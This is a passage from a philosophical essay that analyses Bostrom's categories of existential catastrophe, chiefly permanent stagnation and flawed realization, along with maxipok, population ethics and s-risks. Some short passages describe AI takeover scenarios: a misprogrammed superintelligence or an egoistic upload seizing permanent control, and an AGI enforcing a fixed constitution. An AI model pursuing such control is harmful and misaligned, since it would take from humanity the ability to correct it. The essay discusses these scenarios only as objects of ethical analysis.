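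Cremer and Kemp use nearly the same example against him. They describe people who live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. They think many people would find it strange to treat this as morally equivalent to near-term extinction in a nuclear war.

### The argument in four premises

Bostrom does not argue step by step that a pleasant plateau is a catastrophe, but his paper contains the materials for such an argument:

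1. A humanity with mature technology could create vastly more value than the plateau contains.
2. Value adds up across lives, and a life counts the same whenever it takes place and whether or not the person already exists.
3. Failing to gain value is as serious as losing the same amount.
4. The loss is permanent.

If all of this is true, the plateau is almost exactly as bad as immediate extinction, because both lose nearly all of the possible 10<sup>34</sup> life-years.

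Suppose humanity can either have the plateau for certain or take a gamble that has a one in a million chance of leading to the settlement of the accessible universe and otherwise kills everyone at once. Under the same premises, the gamble yields 10<sup>28</sup> life-years in expectation, ten billion times as many as the plateau. Maxipok would favor the gamble at any nonzero chance of success, because the plateau is an existential catastrophe and choosing it gives no chance of an OK outcome.

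Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, but anyone who refuses the gamble must either doubt a premise or deny that humanity should always maximize expected value.

### Could mature technology create so much more?

Greaves suggests two thresholds for how much of the possible value a catastrophe must destroy. Under the higher one, 90 percent, the premise about technology is true as long as humanity could otherwise have settled ten planets as good as Earth. Bostrom's estimate is based on about 10<sup>16</sup> such planets, and that number could be fifteen orders of magnitude too high without affecting the conclusion.

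The premise is much weaker if people can never live beyond Earth. For it to hold, lives in a mature civilization would have to be ten times as good as lives on the plateau, or ten times as numerous. Bostrom expects progress to overcome much of the disease, poverty and injustice that spoil lives today, but the people on the plateau have already escaped most of that.

People also disagree about what counts as value. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argues that no fact could settle what humanity's "potential" is. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to surpass their biological limits, may think we fulfill it by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think we would do so by returning to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness instead of output. In a later Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism”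 and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres describes Bostrom's idea of potential as subjugating nature, maximizing economic productivity, replacing humanity with a superior species, colonizing the universe and filling it with people in computer simulations.

Torres is right that the facts alone can't settle this, but the argument against the plateau requires much less than that list. Suppose the descendants of the people on the plateau live on a thousand planets, with the same pleasures and virtues. Anyone who thinks a thousand such worlds are better than one already accepts that technology could add enormous value. Anarcho-primitivists don't, because they think the technology would ruin those lives, but then they would probably find the plateau too technological as well. For most other people, the dispute depends on whether more good lives make a better future.

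### Do more good lives make a better future?

According to totalism, a comfortable plateau does count as a catastrophe. Totalism is the view that, as far as well-being is concerned, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Person-affecting views instead hold, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone.

The plateau seems bad for almost nobody. Its inhabitants have good lives, and the people who would have lived on other planets never exist to be harmed. The generation alive when progress stops would lose years of life only if maturity would otherwise have come in time to lengthen their lives. If a billion people each lost 1,000 years, the total loss would be 10<sup>12</sup> life-years, about a millionth of what the plateau contains. If progress stopped centuries short of maturity, nobody alive at the time would lose any years.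 Later generations can hardly claim that they would otherwise have lived longer, because a different history would have produced different people.

On a person-affecting view, the plateau is at worst a limited misfortune. But the same view leaves little reason to want the plateau to last. If possible people lose nothing by never existing, that is also true of the 10<sup>16</sup> people who live on the plateau. If the first generation had freely chosen to have no children, it would have made the outcome worse only for itself.

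Critics of the classification can avoid this result by valuing humanity's survival as an end in itself, without supposing that each additional life adds more value. Cremer and Kemp mention a view of this kind. On such a view, extinction next year is terrible, but the plateau is very good because humanity survives for nearly as long as the Earth can support it. This view seems closer to what most people would say about the example than totalism or a strict person-affecting view.

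Value might also grow ever more slowly with the number of lives, for example if every tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount. The plateau's 10<sup>16</sup> lives are 16 such increases and the 10<sup>32</sup> lives in Bostrom's lower bound are 32, so the plateau would lose half of the possible value instead of almost all of it. That loss is borderline on Greaves's lower threshold of 50 percent and well short of the higher one of 90 percent.

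We can also drop the assumption that timing doesn't matter, but this does little to defend the plateau. If we discounted future lives by 1 percent a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count about 1/23,000 as much as a life today. Distant galaxies would hardly matter, but neither would the plateau's own long future, since more than 99.99 percent of the plateau's value would fall in the first thousand years.

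Some people who accept totalism still object to building it into the terminology. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that if everyone adopted a population ethic that doesn't add up lives, and so saw no need to spread beyond Earth, this would count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favors adding up lives but calls the classification "needlessly biasing". The classification is odd, because it implies that humanity could suffer a catastrophe by changing its mind about a disputed question in ethics.

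### Losing something and never getting it

Even if more good lives would be better, failing to create them might be less serious than destroying existing lives. The nuclear war kills eight billion people, while the plateau takes nothing away from anyone.

The plateau is a great improvement on today and looks like a loss only when we compare it with the best future humanity could have had. Cotton-Barratt and Ord notice this feature of Bostrom's definition. They call an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future an "existential eucatastrophe" and observe that failing to achieve one is itself a catastrophe if we measure ourselves against our most optimistic potential.

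In Current Affairs, Torres attacks the comparison between actual and possible people. Greaves and MacAskill had calculated that if 10<sup>14</sup> lives are still to come, reducing the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines them choosing between a button that saves a million living people and one that makes it very slightly more likely that the 10<sup>14</sup> people will exist. Torres concludes that they would have to flip a coin, which most readers would not do.

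The button case also involves a tiny probability, which could be why people balk, so a case without one is a better test. Suppose the people on the plateau could restart progress and be certain to reach the stars, but a million of them would die without having agreed to it. If forgone lives count exactly as much as lost ones, the choice is easy, since 10<sup>32</sup> lives outweigh a million. I expect many people would find the choice hard, or refuse to restart progress.

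Their refusal would show that they distinguish harm from forgone benefit when deciding what they may do to others, but not that the plateau is as good as the alternative. Someone can think it wrong to kill for a benefit and still regret going without it.

Giving forgone lives a lower weight also does little to weaken the argument. If each counted only a millionth as much as a lost life, the plateau's forgone lives would still be equivalent to 10<sup>26</sup> lost lives, ten billion times the number of lives it contains. To resist the argument, one has to say that forgone lives are not a loss at all, or that no number of them amounts to a disaster.

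In other cases, though, missing out is plainly terrible. Suppose a drug permanently stops the mental development of a healthy ten-year-old, who then lives contentedly to the age of 80. She loses no ability she ever had, and she may never feel that anything is missing, but almost everyone would say that the drug did her grave harm. One could say the same of a civilization that stops developing. But the girl herself is worse off than she would have been, so the plateau resembles her case only if humanity as a whole can be worse off when no individual human is.

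### Never reaching maturity, or never being able to

The loss in the example is permanent, but its cause is unspecified. If an unbreakable regime has blocked research, humanity permanently loses its chance when the regime takes hold.

Suppose instead that people would need 5,000 years of research to reach maturity and could start at any time, but every generation decides not to. They are too far from maturity to count as already mature, and because they never reach it, they meet the definition of permanent stagnation. But Bostrom's general definition refers to the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, and for nearly a billion years nobody destroys it. The potential merely goes unused until too little time remains to do the research. The two definitions agree on the outcome but leave it unclear whether anything went wrong before then.

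Torres thinks "permanent" is too strong, because it excludes a civilization that is severely crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. This exclusion makes sense to someone who adds up value over all time, as long as most of the future is still available afterwards, but much less sense to someone who cares about the people who live through those years.

### The charge of a techno-utopian ideal

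Cremer and Kemp call the framework behind the four classes the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that exploring posthuman ways of living has value; total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we must choose whatever is best for the far future. They object that definitions based on these beliefs make the study of a danger that affects everyone depend on values that few people hold.

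To show how few, they cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men. They acknowledge that an unpopular view can still be true.

These surveys are weak evidence about the plateau. A philosopher can think that more good lives make a better future without being a consequentialist, for example by holding that moral rules limit how we may pursue it. The survey of transhumanists describes who the members were, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many other people would accept some of their premises. The British and American survey described at the start of the report is more relevant, but it asked people to compare death tolls. To test the charge directly, researchers would have to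 describe extinction, the plateau and a settled universe to people, and ask whether the plateau is closer to extinction or to the settled universe.

The charge is correct about totalism, because the judgment that the plateau is comparable to extinction rests on adding up well-being as totalism does. But the class of permanent stagnation doesn't depend on the other two beliefs. It doesn't need transhumanism, since the lower bound of 10<sup>34</sup> life-years counts only biological humans. Longtermism concerns how much priority to give the far future, and people can classify the plateau without settling that.

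Cremer and Kemp credit Bostrom for being open about his values. They think a definition with explicit commitments is easier to reject than an abstract one that refers only to "value" or "potential" and leaves readers to find the author's ideals elsewhere. They suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would condemn, which would not include a billion good years.

### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

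Bostrom argues that people who don't judge outcomes by adding up the value of lives still have reasons to prevent existential catastrophes. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 proposed basing this part of ethics on a commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". The project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, artistic and cultural traditions, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. Adams thinks we owe this project some loyalty. Since an existential catastrophe would end or drastically curtail the project, Bostrom concludes that Adams's view gives us a strong reason to avoid one.

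Adams's view is a better reason to call extinction a catastrophe than to call the plateau one, because on the plateau justice, family life and art continue for more than 30 million generations. The search for knowledge probably suffers, and may stop altogether. Adams also thinks the shape of human history matters, and he might see something stunted in a history that develops for a few thousand years and then stays the same for a billion. But his view does not imply that this is nearly as bad as extinction.

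Bostrom's other appeals have similar limits:

- *Preferences.* An existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. People today who hope their descendants will reach the stars would not get their wish. But the inhabitants of the plateau may be content, and there are far more of them.
- *Democratic deliberation.* Bostrom thinks most people would support reducing existential risk if they thought about it carefully. This is plausible for nuclear war, but how they would judge a pleasant plateau is exactly what Cremer and Kemp dispute.
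- *Duties to ancestors and descendants.* Bostrom suggests that we should preserve what our ancestors passed on to us and convey it to our descendants. On the plateau every generation does so until the Earth gives out.
- *Duties to other animals.* In a note he mentions that we might one day be able to help wild animals that suffer. A plateau could permanently rule this out, which would be a serious cost even if no human being missed anything.

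Bostrom's better argument is that we should keep our options open. We may be confused about what is valuable, and perhaps can't yet imagine the best outcomes. So he recommends aiming for a state in which humanity has better judgment, better coordination and more powerful technology, without having corrupted its values. A mature civilization could still choose a simple life on Earth if it decided that was best, but people stuck on a plateau could not get more if they decided they wanted it. So even someone who only suspects that more lives might make a better future has some reason to avoid a permanent plateau.

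Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can keep options open without first choosing among values. They criticize Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on its potential. They argue that we can't know what threatens our potential without already having some idea of what it is. For example, a transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat, while someone with different values may worry about faster progress.

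Developing toward technological maturity may also risk extinction, which would close every option. Wanting to keep options open therefore doesn't clearly favor taking that risk over staying on a safe plateau, especially if its inhabitants could resume development later.

### Is it safe to stand still?

Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can last a long time on the launch pad and a very long time in space, but in between it burns fuel and can't stay where it is for long. If the crew cut the thrust so that it just hovers, it will stay up a little longer and then crash. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks the present human condition is a similar transition, so humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state.

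The analogy supports his view only if a plateau resembles hovering. The billion-year plateau doesn't, because it lasts by stipulation. The analogy does give a reason to doubt that such a plateau could exist.

At the upper limit on natural extinction risk mentioned earlier, 1 in 870,000 per year, humanity would last another 870,000 years on average, less than a thousandth of a billion years. To have a 50 percent chance of lasting a billion years, it would need an annual risk from natural and human causes together below about 1 in 1.4 billion. Some of the necessary protection doesn't require full maturity, and Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build a defense against asteroids. But a society with a space industry probably also has the knowledge to make terrible weapons, and it would have to avoid using them for thousands of times longer than the human species has existed.

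A real plateau would therefore probably end much sooner, which is a strong reason not to choose one for the sake of safety. But this wouldn't make the billion-year version a catastrophe if humanity somehow achieved it.

### A disaster by definition

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom warned against blaming technology for the largest existential risks. He wrote that, under his definition of such risks, failing to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster, so technology gives us our only chance of avoiding one.

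He acknowledges that this result comes from his definition, not from studying societies without advanced technology. All such societies end in disaster because he defines disaster to include any future that falls permanently short of posthumanity.

A related factual claim is that people without advanced technology could not survive the brightening of the sun, but that is about a billion years away. Bostrom says in the same paper that the greatest risks over the next couple of centuries seem to come from advanced technological civilization itself, and that it would be misguided to put the total probability of disaster below 25 percent. A society without such technology might well be less likely to go extinct in that period.

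So the 2002 remark can't show that the risks of technology are worth taking. To decide that, we would have to weigh a long, modest future against a chance of a vast one and a chance of early death, but the definition already counts the modest future as a failure. That verdict needs an argument as well as a definition, and the four premises can provide one.

Bostrom is more careful in the 2013 paper, because he doesn't make existential catastrophes bad by definition. We can then use the definition to decide whether the plateau is permanent stagnation, and argue separately about whether it is bad. This answers part of the techno-utopian charge, since someone can use the classes without sharing Bostrom's values. But people who don't share those values will find maxipok harder to defend, because the rule treats every future in the four classes as one to avoid.

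Bostrom never treated the plateau as the most urgent case. In 2002 he thought a "crunch", his term then for stagnation, was much less likely than sudden extinction and should not dominate people's thinking unless development slowed substantially.

### A catastrophe without an event

Ordinary catastrophes happen at a particular time. If every generation on the plateau declines to resume research, it is hard to identify a time when anything happened. Greaves raises the same problem for space settlement. The first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would naturally count as an event, but never settling another planet would be, in her words, "a non-event in the literal sense". One could therefore count space settlement as a eucatastrophe without counting the failure to settle space as a catastrophe.

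Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point about a planet where life might have arisen but never did. It seems clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. They also note that "catastrophe" classically meant a sudden turn, which the plateau lacks.

Arepo suggests extinction as another possible event. If people who never leave Earth die out much sooner than they would have in space, most of the lost value comes from their premature extinction, so one could date the loss to that extinction and drop the separate category. But the plateau loses most of its value because its population is small, not because it ends early. Even if its billion people moved to a new planet every billion years and lasted a thousand billion years, they would have 10<sup>21</sup> life-years, only one part in 10<sup>13</sup> of Bostrom's lower bound.

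Greaves allows that an event that makes space settlement much less likely could be an existential catastrophe. This covers a plateau under an unbreakable regime, where the regime's takeover is the catastrophe. It doesn't cover a plateau that people drift into or keep choosing.

If we use "catastrophe" for the outcome of a whole history, as Bostrom does in his classes, the word can cover all these cases. People could then spend their entire lives inside a catastrophe without having any reason to notice. If we reserve the word for events, some plateaus contain a catastrophe and others, with exactly the same number of equally good lives, do not.

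Whether existential catastrophes are defined as events or as outcomes affects what preventing them involves. If they are events, prevention means stopping a takeover or an irreversible ban. If they are outcomes, it also means persuading a contented and peaceful society to start developing again, even though its members cannot see that anything has gone wrong.

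## Flawed realization when mature technology is put to poor use

Humanity could avoid permanent stagnation, gain the means to build a much better future, and then waste them. Bostrom classes such outcomes as flawed realization.

Flawed realization is called unconsummated if humanity never uses its mature technology well, and ephemeral if humanity uses it well at first but its situation is bound to deteriorate.

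Bostrom counts an unconsummated realization as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies or suffers, because humanity's future could be so long that a lasting inefficiency adds up to an enormous loss.

### The two tests

A future belongs in this class only if its flaw is both *dismal*, leaving only a small part of the possible value within reach, and *irremediable*, meaning nobody can feasibly fix it.

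The second condition excludes civilizations that begin badly but recover. Suppose a mature civilization spends its first 100,000 years covering planets with monuments to its founders and then reforms. It has lost some time and a few planets, but it can still use nearly all the resources it could ever reach. Bostrom therefore recommends asking whether conditions at maturity offer a good prospect of realizing a large total amount of value over the rest of the universe's lifetime.

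A mature civilization can do almost anything, but a flaw in it could still be irremediable if no one with the power to fix it would ever choose to. For example, if unconscious machines replaced humanity, they would be able to fill the universe with conscious beings, since a mature civilization can by definition create sentient minds, but they might never have a reason to. "Feasibly" must therefore cover motivation as well as technical ability, because otherwise hardly any flaw in a mature civilization would be irremediable.

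*Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways such choices could become fixed. Rulers could have an artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, enforce a constitution. The AI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload them to check that its goals hadn't drifted. Alternatively, groups with different values could divide up space. If a group can defend a star system even against a much stronger attacker, the first division may last indefinitely.

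### Rich futures with little value in them

Bostrom's main example of unconsummated realization is a civilization of machines without conscious experience. However wealthy and capable it became, it would be "in a relevant sense uninhabited".

People might even choose this future. Toby Ord gives it as an example of a "desired dystopia", a bad permanent outcome that many people at the time favor. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes his version, in which we deliberately replace ourselves with machines that can't feel, not realizing how much less valuable they are. No one would discover the mistake later, because the machines would have no experiences.

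Consciousness doesn't have to disappear altogether for a future to be flawed. Bostrom gives three milder cases:

- There is much less consciousness than a better use of resources would have produced.
- There is a vast amount of experience, but the minds are far less happy than they could have been.
- There are vast numbers of very happy minds, but the future lacks some other crucial ingredient.

The second case could come about through law. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organization Forethought, MacAskill (2025) considers a future in which people own digital minds as they own software today. Even if those minds never suffered, they could be much worse off than they might have been. He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, also consider giving digital minds full voting rights. If the minds multiplied faster than people, they would soon control most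 decisions. On views that give special importance to human values, almost everything worthwhile could then be lost.

Bostrom does not say what the missing ingredient in the third case is, and the answer depends on the theory of well-being. Suppose the future consists of blissful machines with no real autonomy or personal growth. Hedonists think well-being consists only of good and bad experiences, so they may regard this as close to the best possible future. People who think that knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are also good in themselves may think it has lost almost everything of value. They would prefer a future of striving, discovery and love, which a hedonist might regard as a huge waste of resources that could have produced bliss. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the theories have similar practical implications today, because most of what makes people happy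 is also good according to the other theories. The implications diverge once a civilization can design new kinds of minds.

In a note, Bostrom adds that if helping wild animals that suffer is an important value, then reaching maturity in a way that never brings them help could count as flawed realization. It is hard to call this outcome "dismally" flawed if people settle billions of galaxies and the neglected animals all live on Earth, since these animals' suffering would be a minute part of the total. The case is much stronger if settlers create wild ecosystems on other planets and neglect the animals there too, a possibility that *Venn diagrams* mentions.

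Some judgments of this kind are uncontroversial. Bostrom expects general agreement that a small, miserable population that leaves its great technological capabilities unused would be a flawed realization. He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy, noting that we can tell a black hole is not a democracy without making a value judgment, while other cases require one.

### Futures that reflect one mind or one creed

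In 2002 Bostrom described three futures of this sort under his earlier heading of "shrieks":

- *A single enhanced upload takes over.* An uploaded human mind could improve its own intelligence, use the gain to find further improvements, and quickly become far more powerful than everyone else. It might then prevent other people from uploading, and the world would reflect one egoist's preferences.
- *A badly programmed superintelligence takes over.* It carries out whatever faulty goals its makers gave it by mistake.
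- *A repressive world government takes control.* Acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, it allows only a small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A small group could set up such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

He thought such cases had a substantial probability and would count as shrieks under most reasonable ideas of what is desirable.

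In the 2013 scheme, all three are unconsummated realizations, provided that the ruling power has mature technology and nobody can remove that power. Having mature technology distinguishes the world government from the regime in a plateau, which holds technology back.

*Beyond Existential Risk* points out, however, that a permanent dictator could create anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. In Bostrom's cases, the outcome is flawed because the ruler's goals are bad and nobody else can correct them.

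### Where does "a small part" begin?

Bostrom gives no figure for how little value makes a future dismal. Greaves's stricter threshold for an existential catastrophe, a 90 percent loss of value, is a natural one to borrow. Her lower threshold, a 50 percent loss, would leave too much value to call a small part.

Any threshold produces an odd result. Suppose it is 10 percent of the attainable value. A mature future that permanently achieves 9 percent is then an existential catastrophe, and one that achieves 11 percent is not. If nothing later ruins the 11 percent future, it is an "OK outcome" under maxipok, just like a future that achieves everything. Yet the difference between 11 and 100 percent is more than 40 times the difference between 9 and 11 percent. If Bostrom's largest estimate of 10<sup>54</sup> life-years is right, the 11 percent future falls 8.9 × 10<sup>53</sup> life-years short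 of the maximum without being a catastrophe.

This could lead people who follow maxipok to make things worse. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, new biological weapons create a 1 percent risk that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural diversity would permanently make civilization 5 percent less valuable. Without the government, humanity can expect 99 percent of the value of a free future, compared with 95 percent under it. People who follow maxipok would still choose the government, because a 5 percent loss is not drastic.

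Bostrom has acknowledged that the concept works best when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggests they might, because many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible path. On this view, a future that permanently achieves 11 percent of the possible value would be rare, because a civilization good enough to get that far would keep improving.

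*Beyond Existential Risk* gives two reasons to doubt this. People with power may learn what is morally best and not care, or may avoid hearing arguments that could change their minds. Resources may also be divided among groups. If groups that use resources well control a third of the galaxies and the rest produce almost nothing of value, humanity gets about a third of the possible value. The second reason seems especially strong, because the total can fall anywhere between nothing and everything even if each group's use of its resources is either excellent or worthless.

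Another problem is that Bostrom compares a flawed future with the value that "could otherwise have been realized". Suppose humanity settles every suitable planet in the accessible universe and biological people live there happily until the stars burn out, but it has irrevocably ruled out emulated minds. Bostrom estimates that such a future would contain 10<sup>34</sup> life-years, compared with 10<sup>54</sup> if minds were emulated, or one part in 10<sup>20</sup>. If emulated years are as valuable as biological ones, this future is a dismally flawed realization, although most people would call it a triumph.

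### The worry that nearly every mature future is flawed

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a general version of this result in *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay in the *Better Futures* series. They argue that the best futures are a narrow target, so humanity could survive, grow rich and avoid every obvious disaster but still miss out on most of the value it could have achieved.

They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, one so good that only one possible future in 10,000 turns out better. They measure value by comparing futures to gambles, with extinction set at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction.

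MacAskill and Moorhouse use a "common-sense utopia" as their test case. In it, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, war has ended, and neither animals nor digital minds suffer much. They give three arguments that such a future could be less than half as good as the best possible one, though most people would probably guess otherwise.

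**Serious moral flaws are common and easy to miss.** Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. A future utopia could have flaws just as hard to see. For example, it might have far too few people, and its inhabitants would have no reason to feel the absence of those who never existed. People could also engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they are content with very little.

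**One flaw can spoil an otherwise good future** if the future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and scale, rather than their sum. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, each measured from 0 to 1. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If the lowest score had been 0.90, the product would have been 0.64.

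MacAskill and Moorhouse then imagine that each factor's score is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future has about 3 percent of the maximum value, and three quarters of futures have less than 3.5 percent. The same assumptions give these results for other numbers of factors:

| Number of factors | Average value of a future | Share of futures with at least a tenth of the maximum value |
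|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.015% |

The last column is harsher than their own standard because it compares futures with a perfect score, while they compare futures with the best feasible one. With five factors, a future in the top tenth of a percent scores only 0.48. Measured against 0.48, about one future in five reaches a tenth of the value, and the rest are dismal by the 90 percent standard.

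MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most theories of value are "fussy", meaning that they count very few likely futures as mostly great. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that fills the Milky Way has only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so even a civilization that settled all those galaxies would fall short of a mostly great future unless it used most of its resources in nearly the best way.

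A theory can avoid this by setting an upper limit on value, so that a common-sense utopia is already close to the maximum. They argue that this rarely helps:

- If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilizations, humanity changes the total so little that value is still nearly proportional to humanity's own resources.
- If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and the theory adds up good and bad things separately, a tiny amount of suffering does great damage. Suppose one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the upper limit, and one solar system of misery counts equally on the other side. Then a civilization with 10<sup>22</sup> star systems is no longer mostly great if just one of them is miserable.
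- If the theory subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, many futures do count as mostly great. But then a future of a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, goes from no better than extinction to mostly great when someone adds a single happy solar system.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, then by Bostrom's definition almost any mature future is dismally flawed, including the common-sense utopia. MacAskill instead reserves "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value and treats the quality of futures without one as a separate problem, which he calls Flourishing. This keeps utopias off the list of catastrophes, but the separation is hard to maintain. One of his illustrations has a 99 percent chance of survival, with surviving futures averaging 1 percent of the best feasible value. That 99 percent loss is well past Greaves's stricter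 threshold.

Still, to count as a flawed realization, a future must also be irremediable, meaning that it has permanently closed off something better. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state from which society can guide itself toward near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In such a state, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully. A small utopia that remained open to change in this way would not be a catastrophe, even if it had so far realized only a tiny fraction of the possible value.

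The value of preventing catastrophe relative to improving the futures that avoid it depends on the estimates used. In MacAskill's main example, humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the futures in which it succeeds average 10 percent of the best feasible value. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 percent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), 36 times as much. MacAskill admits that improving surviving futures is probably harder, so he concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

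### How strong is the argument?

The product model is an illustration, not evidence, because its result depends almost entirely on the number of independent factors, as the table shows, and nobody knows that number. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* extends the reasoning to hundreds of factors, with which one could expect the average future to be worth only 10<sup>-20</sup> as much as a near-best one. With random scores, 66 factors are enough for that. Since the result can be anything from half the value to practically none, the model can't be used to estimate how flawed mature futures are likely to be. It does show that a few independent ways to fail would be enough to make most futures poor.

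Random scores also leave out people's efforts to do well. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this point and address it in the next essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They note that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for designs that fly. People can reach a narrow target if they aim well, so the argument shows at most that humanity is unlikely to reach a near-best future by accident.

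It is also uncertain whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, and *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that is little evidence of which arrangements people are likely to choose, just as the rarity of working cars among those arrangements doesn't make General Motors likely to fail at building one. The evidence from human experience is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is far from showing differences of a thousandfold. In informal polls, people generally refused a 50 percent risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though they may simply not want to die.

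The strongest objection is probably that the scale, which is defined by gambles, has implications hardly anyone believes on first hearing. If a common-sense utopia is worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible future, then a 0.1 percent chance of the best future, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such comparisons are counterintuitive, but argue that every theory that avoids them has serious problems of its own. They also note that ranking the gamble higher doesn't commit anyone to taking it, since gambling with other people's lives may be wrong.

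They grant that futures far short of the best could be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms", so someone who accepts their argument might still not want to call the utopia a catastrophe. The word "dismally" suggests misery, but Bostrom defines it purely by comparison. It may be clearest to keep his definition without the suggestion of misery. A flawed realization is then a future in which most of the possible value is permanently lost, and some such futures would be very pleasant to live in.

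### Futures worse than extinction

A technologically mature future could also contain so much suffering that extinction would have been better. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a world ruled by an egoistic upload could in the worst case be "worse than worthless". The 2013 definition of flawed realization covers such futures, since a future with negative value realizes even less than a small part of the possible value. The class can therefore include both pleasant but mediocre futures and permanently terrible ones.

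On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, a poor but pleasant mature future might be worth 0.05. A hell might be worth −1 if suffering and happiness count equally, and far lower if suffering counts for more. One illustration by MacAskill and Moorhouse includes a view on which the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. On that view, the difference between two flawed realizations can be thousands of times as large as the difference between extinction and the best feasible future.

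Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, gives the same weight to avoiding every flawed realization, however good or bad it is. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. One policy has a 90 percent chance of the best future and a 10 percent chance of a pleasant but flawed one worth 0.05. Another has a 95 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of a hell worth −1. Maxipok favors the second policy because its risk of catastrophe is lower, although the first has a slightly higher expected value, 0.905 against 0.90. If the hell is worth −100, the second policy's expected value is about −4, much worse than certain extinction.

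Bostrom mentions that a "hellish" column beyond "crushing" in his grid of risks could represent the difference, but he doesn't explore it. Other writers have developed the subject under the name *s-risks*, or risks of astronomical suffering. *Venn diagrams* gives the usual definition, from 2017, as a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies these risks, has a revised definition that requires amounts of suffering that are significant relative to expected future suffering. Lukas Gloor, who used to work there, explains that the old definition could include a galaxy-sized utopia where people still get occasional headaches, and readers wrongly concluded that the group wanted to prevent such a future.

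An s-risk need not be an existential risk. The center gives the example of a universe that is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If the two count equally, it has half the value of a universe full of happiness, so it is not a catastrophe on Greaves's stricter threshold, though it contains suffering on an unimaginable scale. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the universe has no net value, and if it counts more, extinction would have been better. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much, which would make this universe worse than an empty one.

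Not all hellish futures are flawed realizations. A tyranny that keeps each generation in slavery and also blocks technology is a permanent stagnation. The classes are based on whether humanity survives and what it makes of its potential, while "hellish" describes how bad life is for those who exist. It therefore seems better to rate hellish severity separately, as Bostrom's note suggests, than to create a fifth class. A separate rating would distinguish a hellish stagnation or flawed realization from a pleasant one.

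Such a rating would need a scale that extends very far down. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical "infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. Someone could try to end it with a technology that either painlessly ends civilization or makes the hell ten times as large. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, this is worth trying only if the chance of enlarging the hell is below 10 percent. (The paper attaches the 10 percent to the wrong outcome, but its assumptions imply this.) Since one could always add more victims, there seems to be no limit to how bad an outcome could be.

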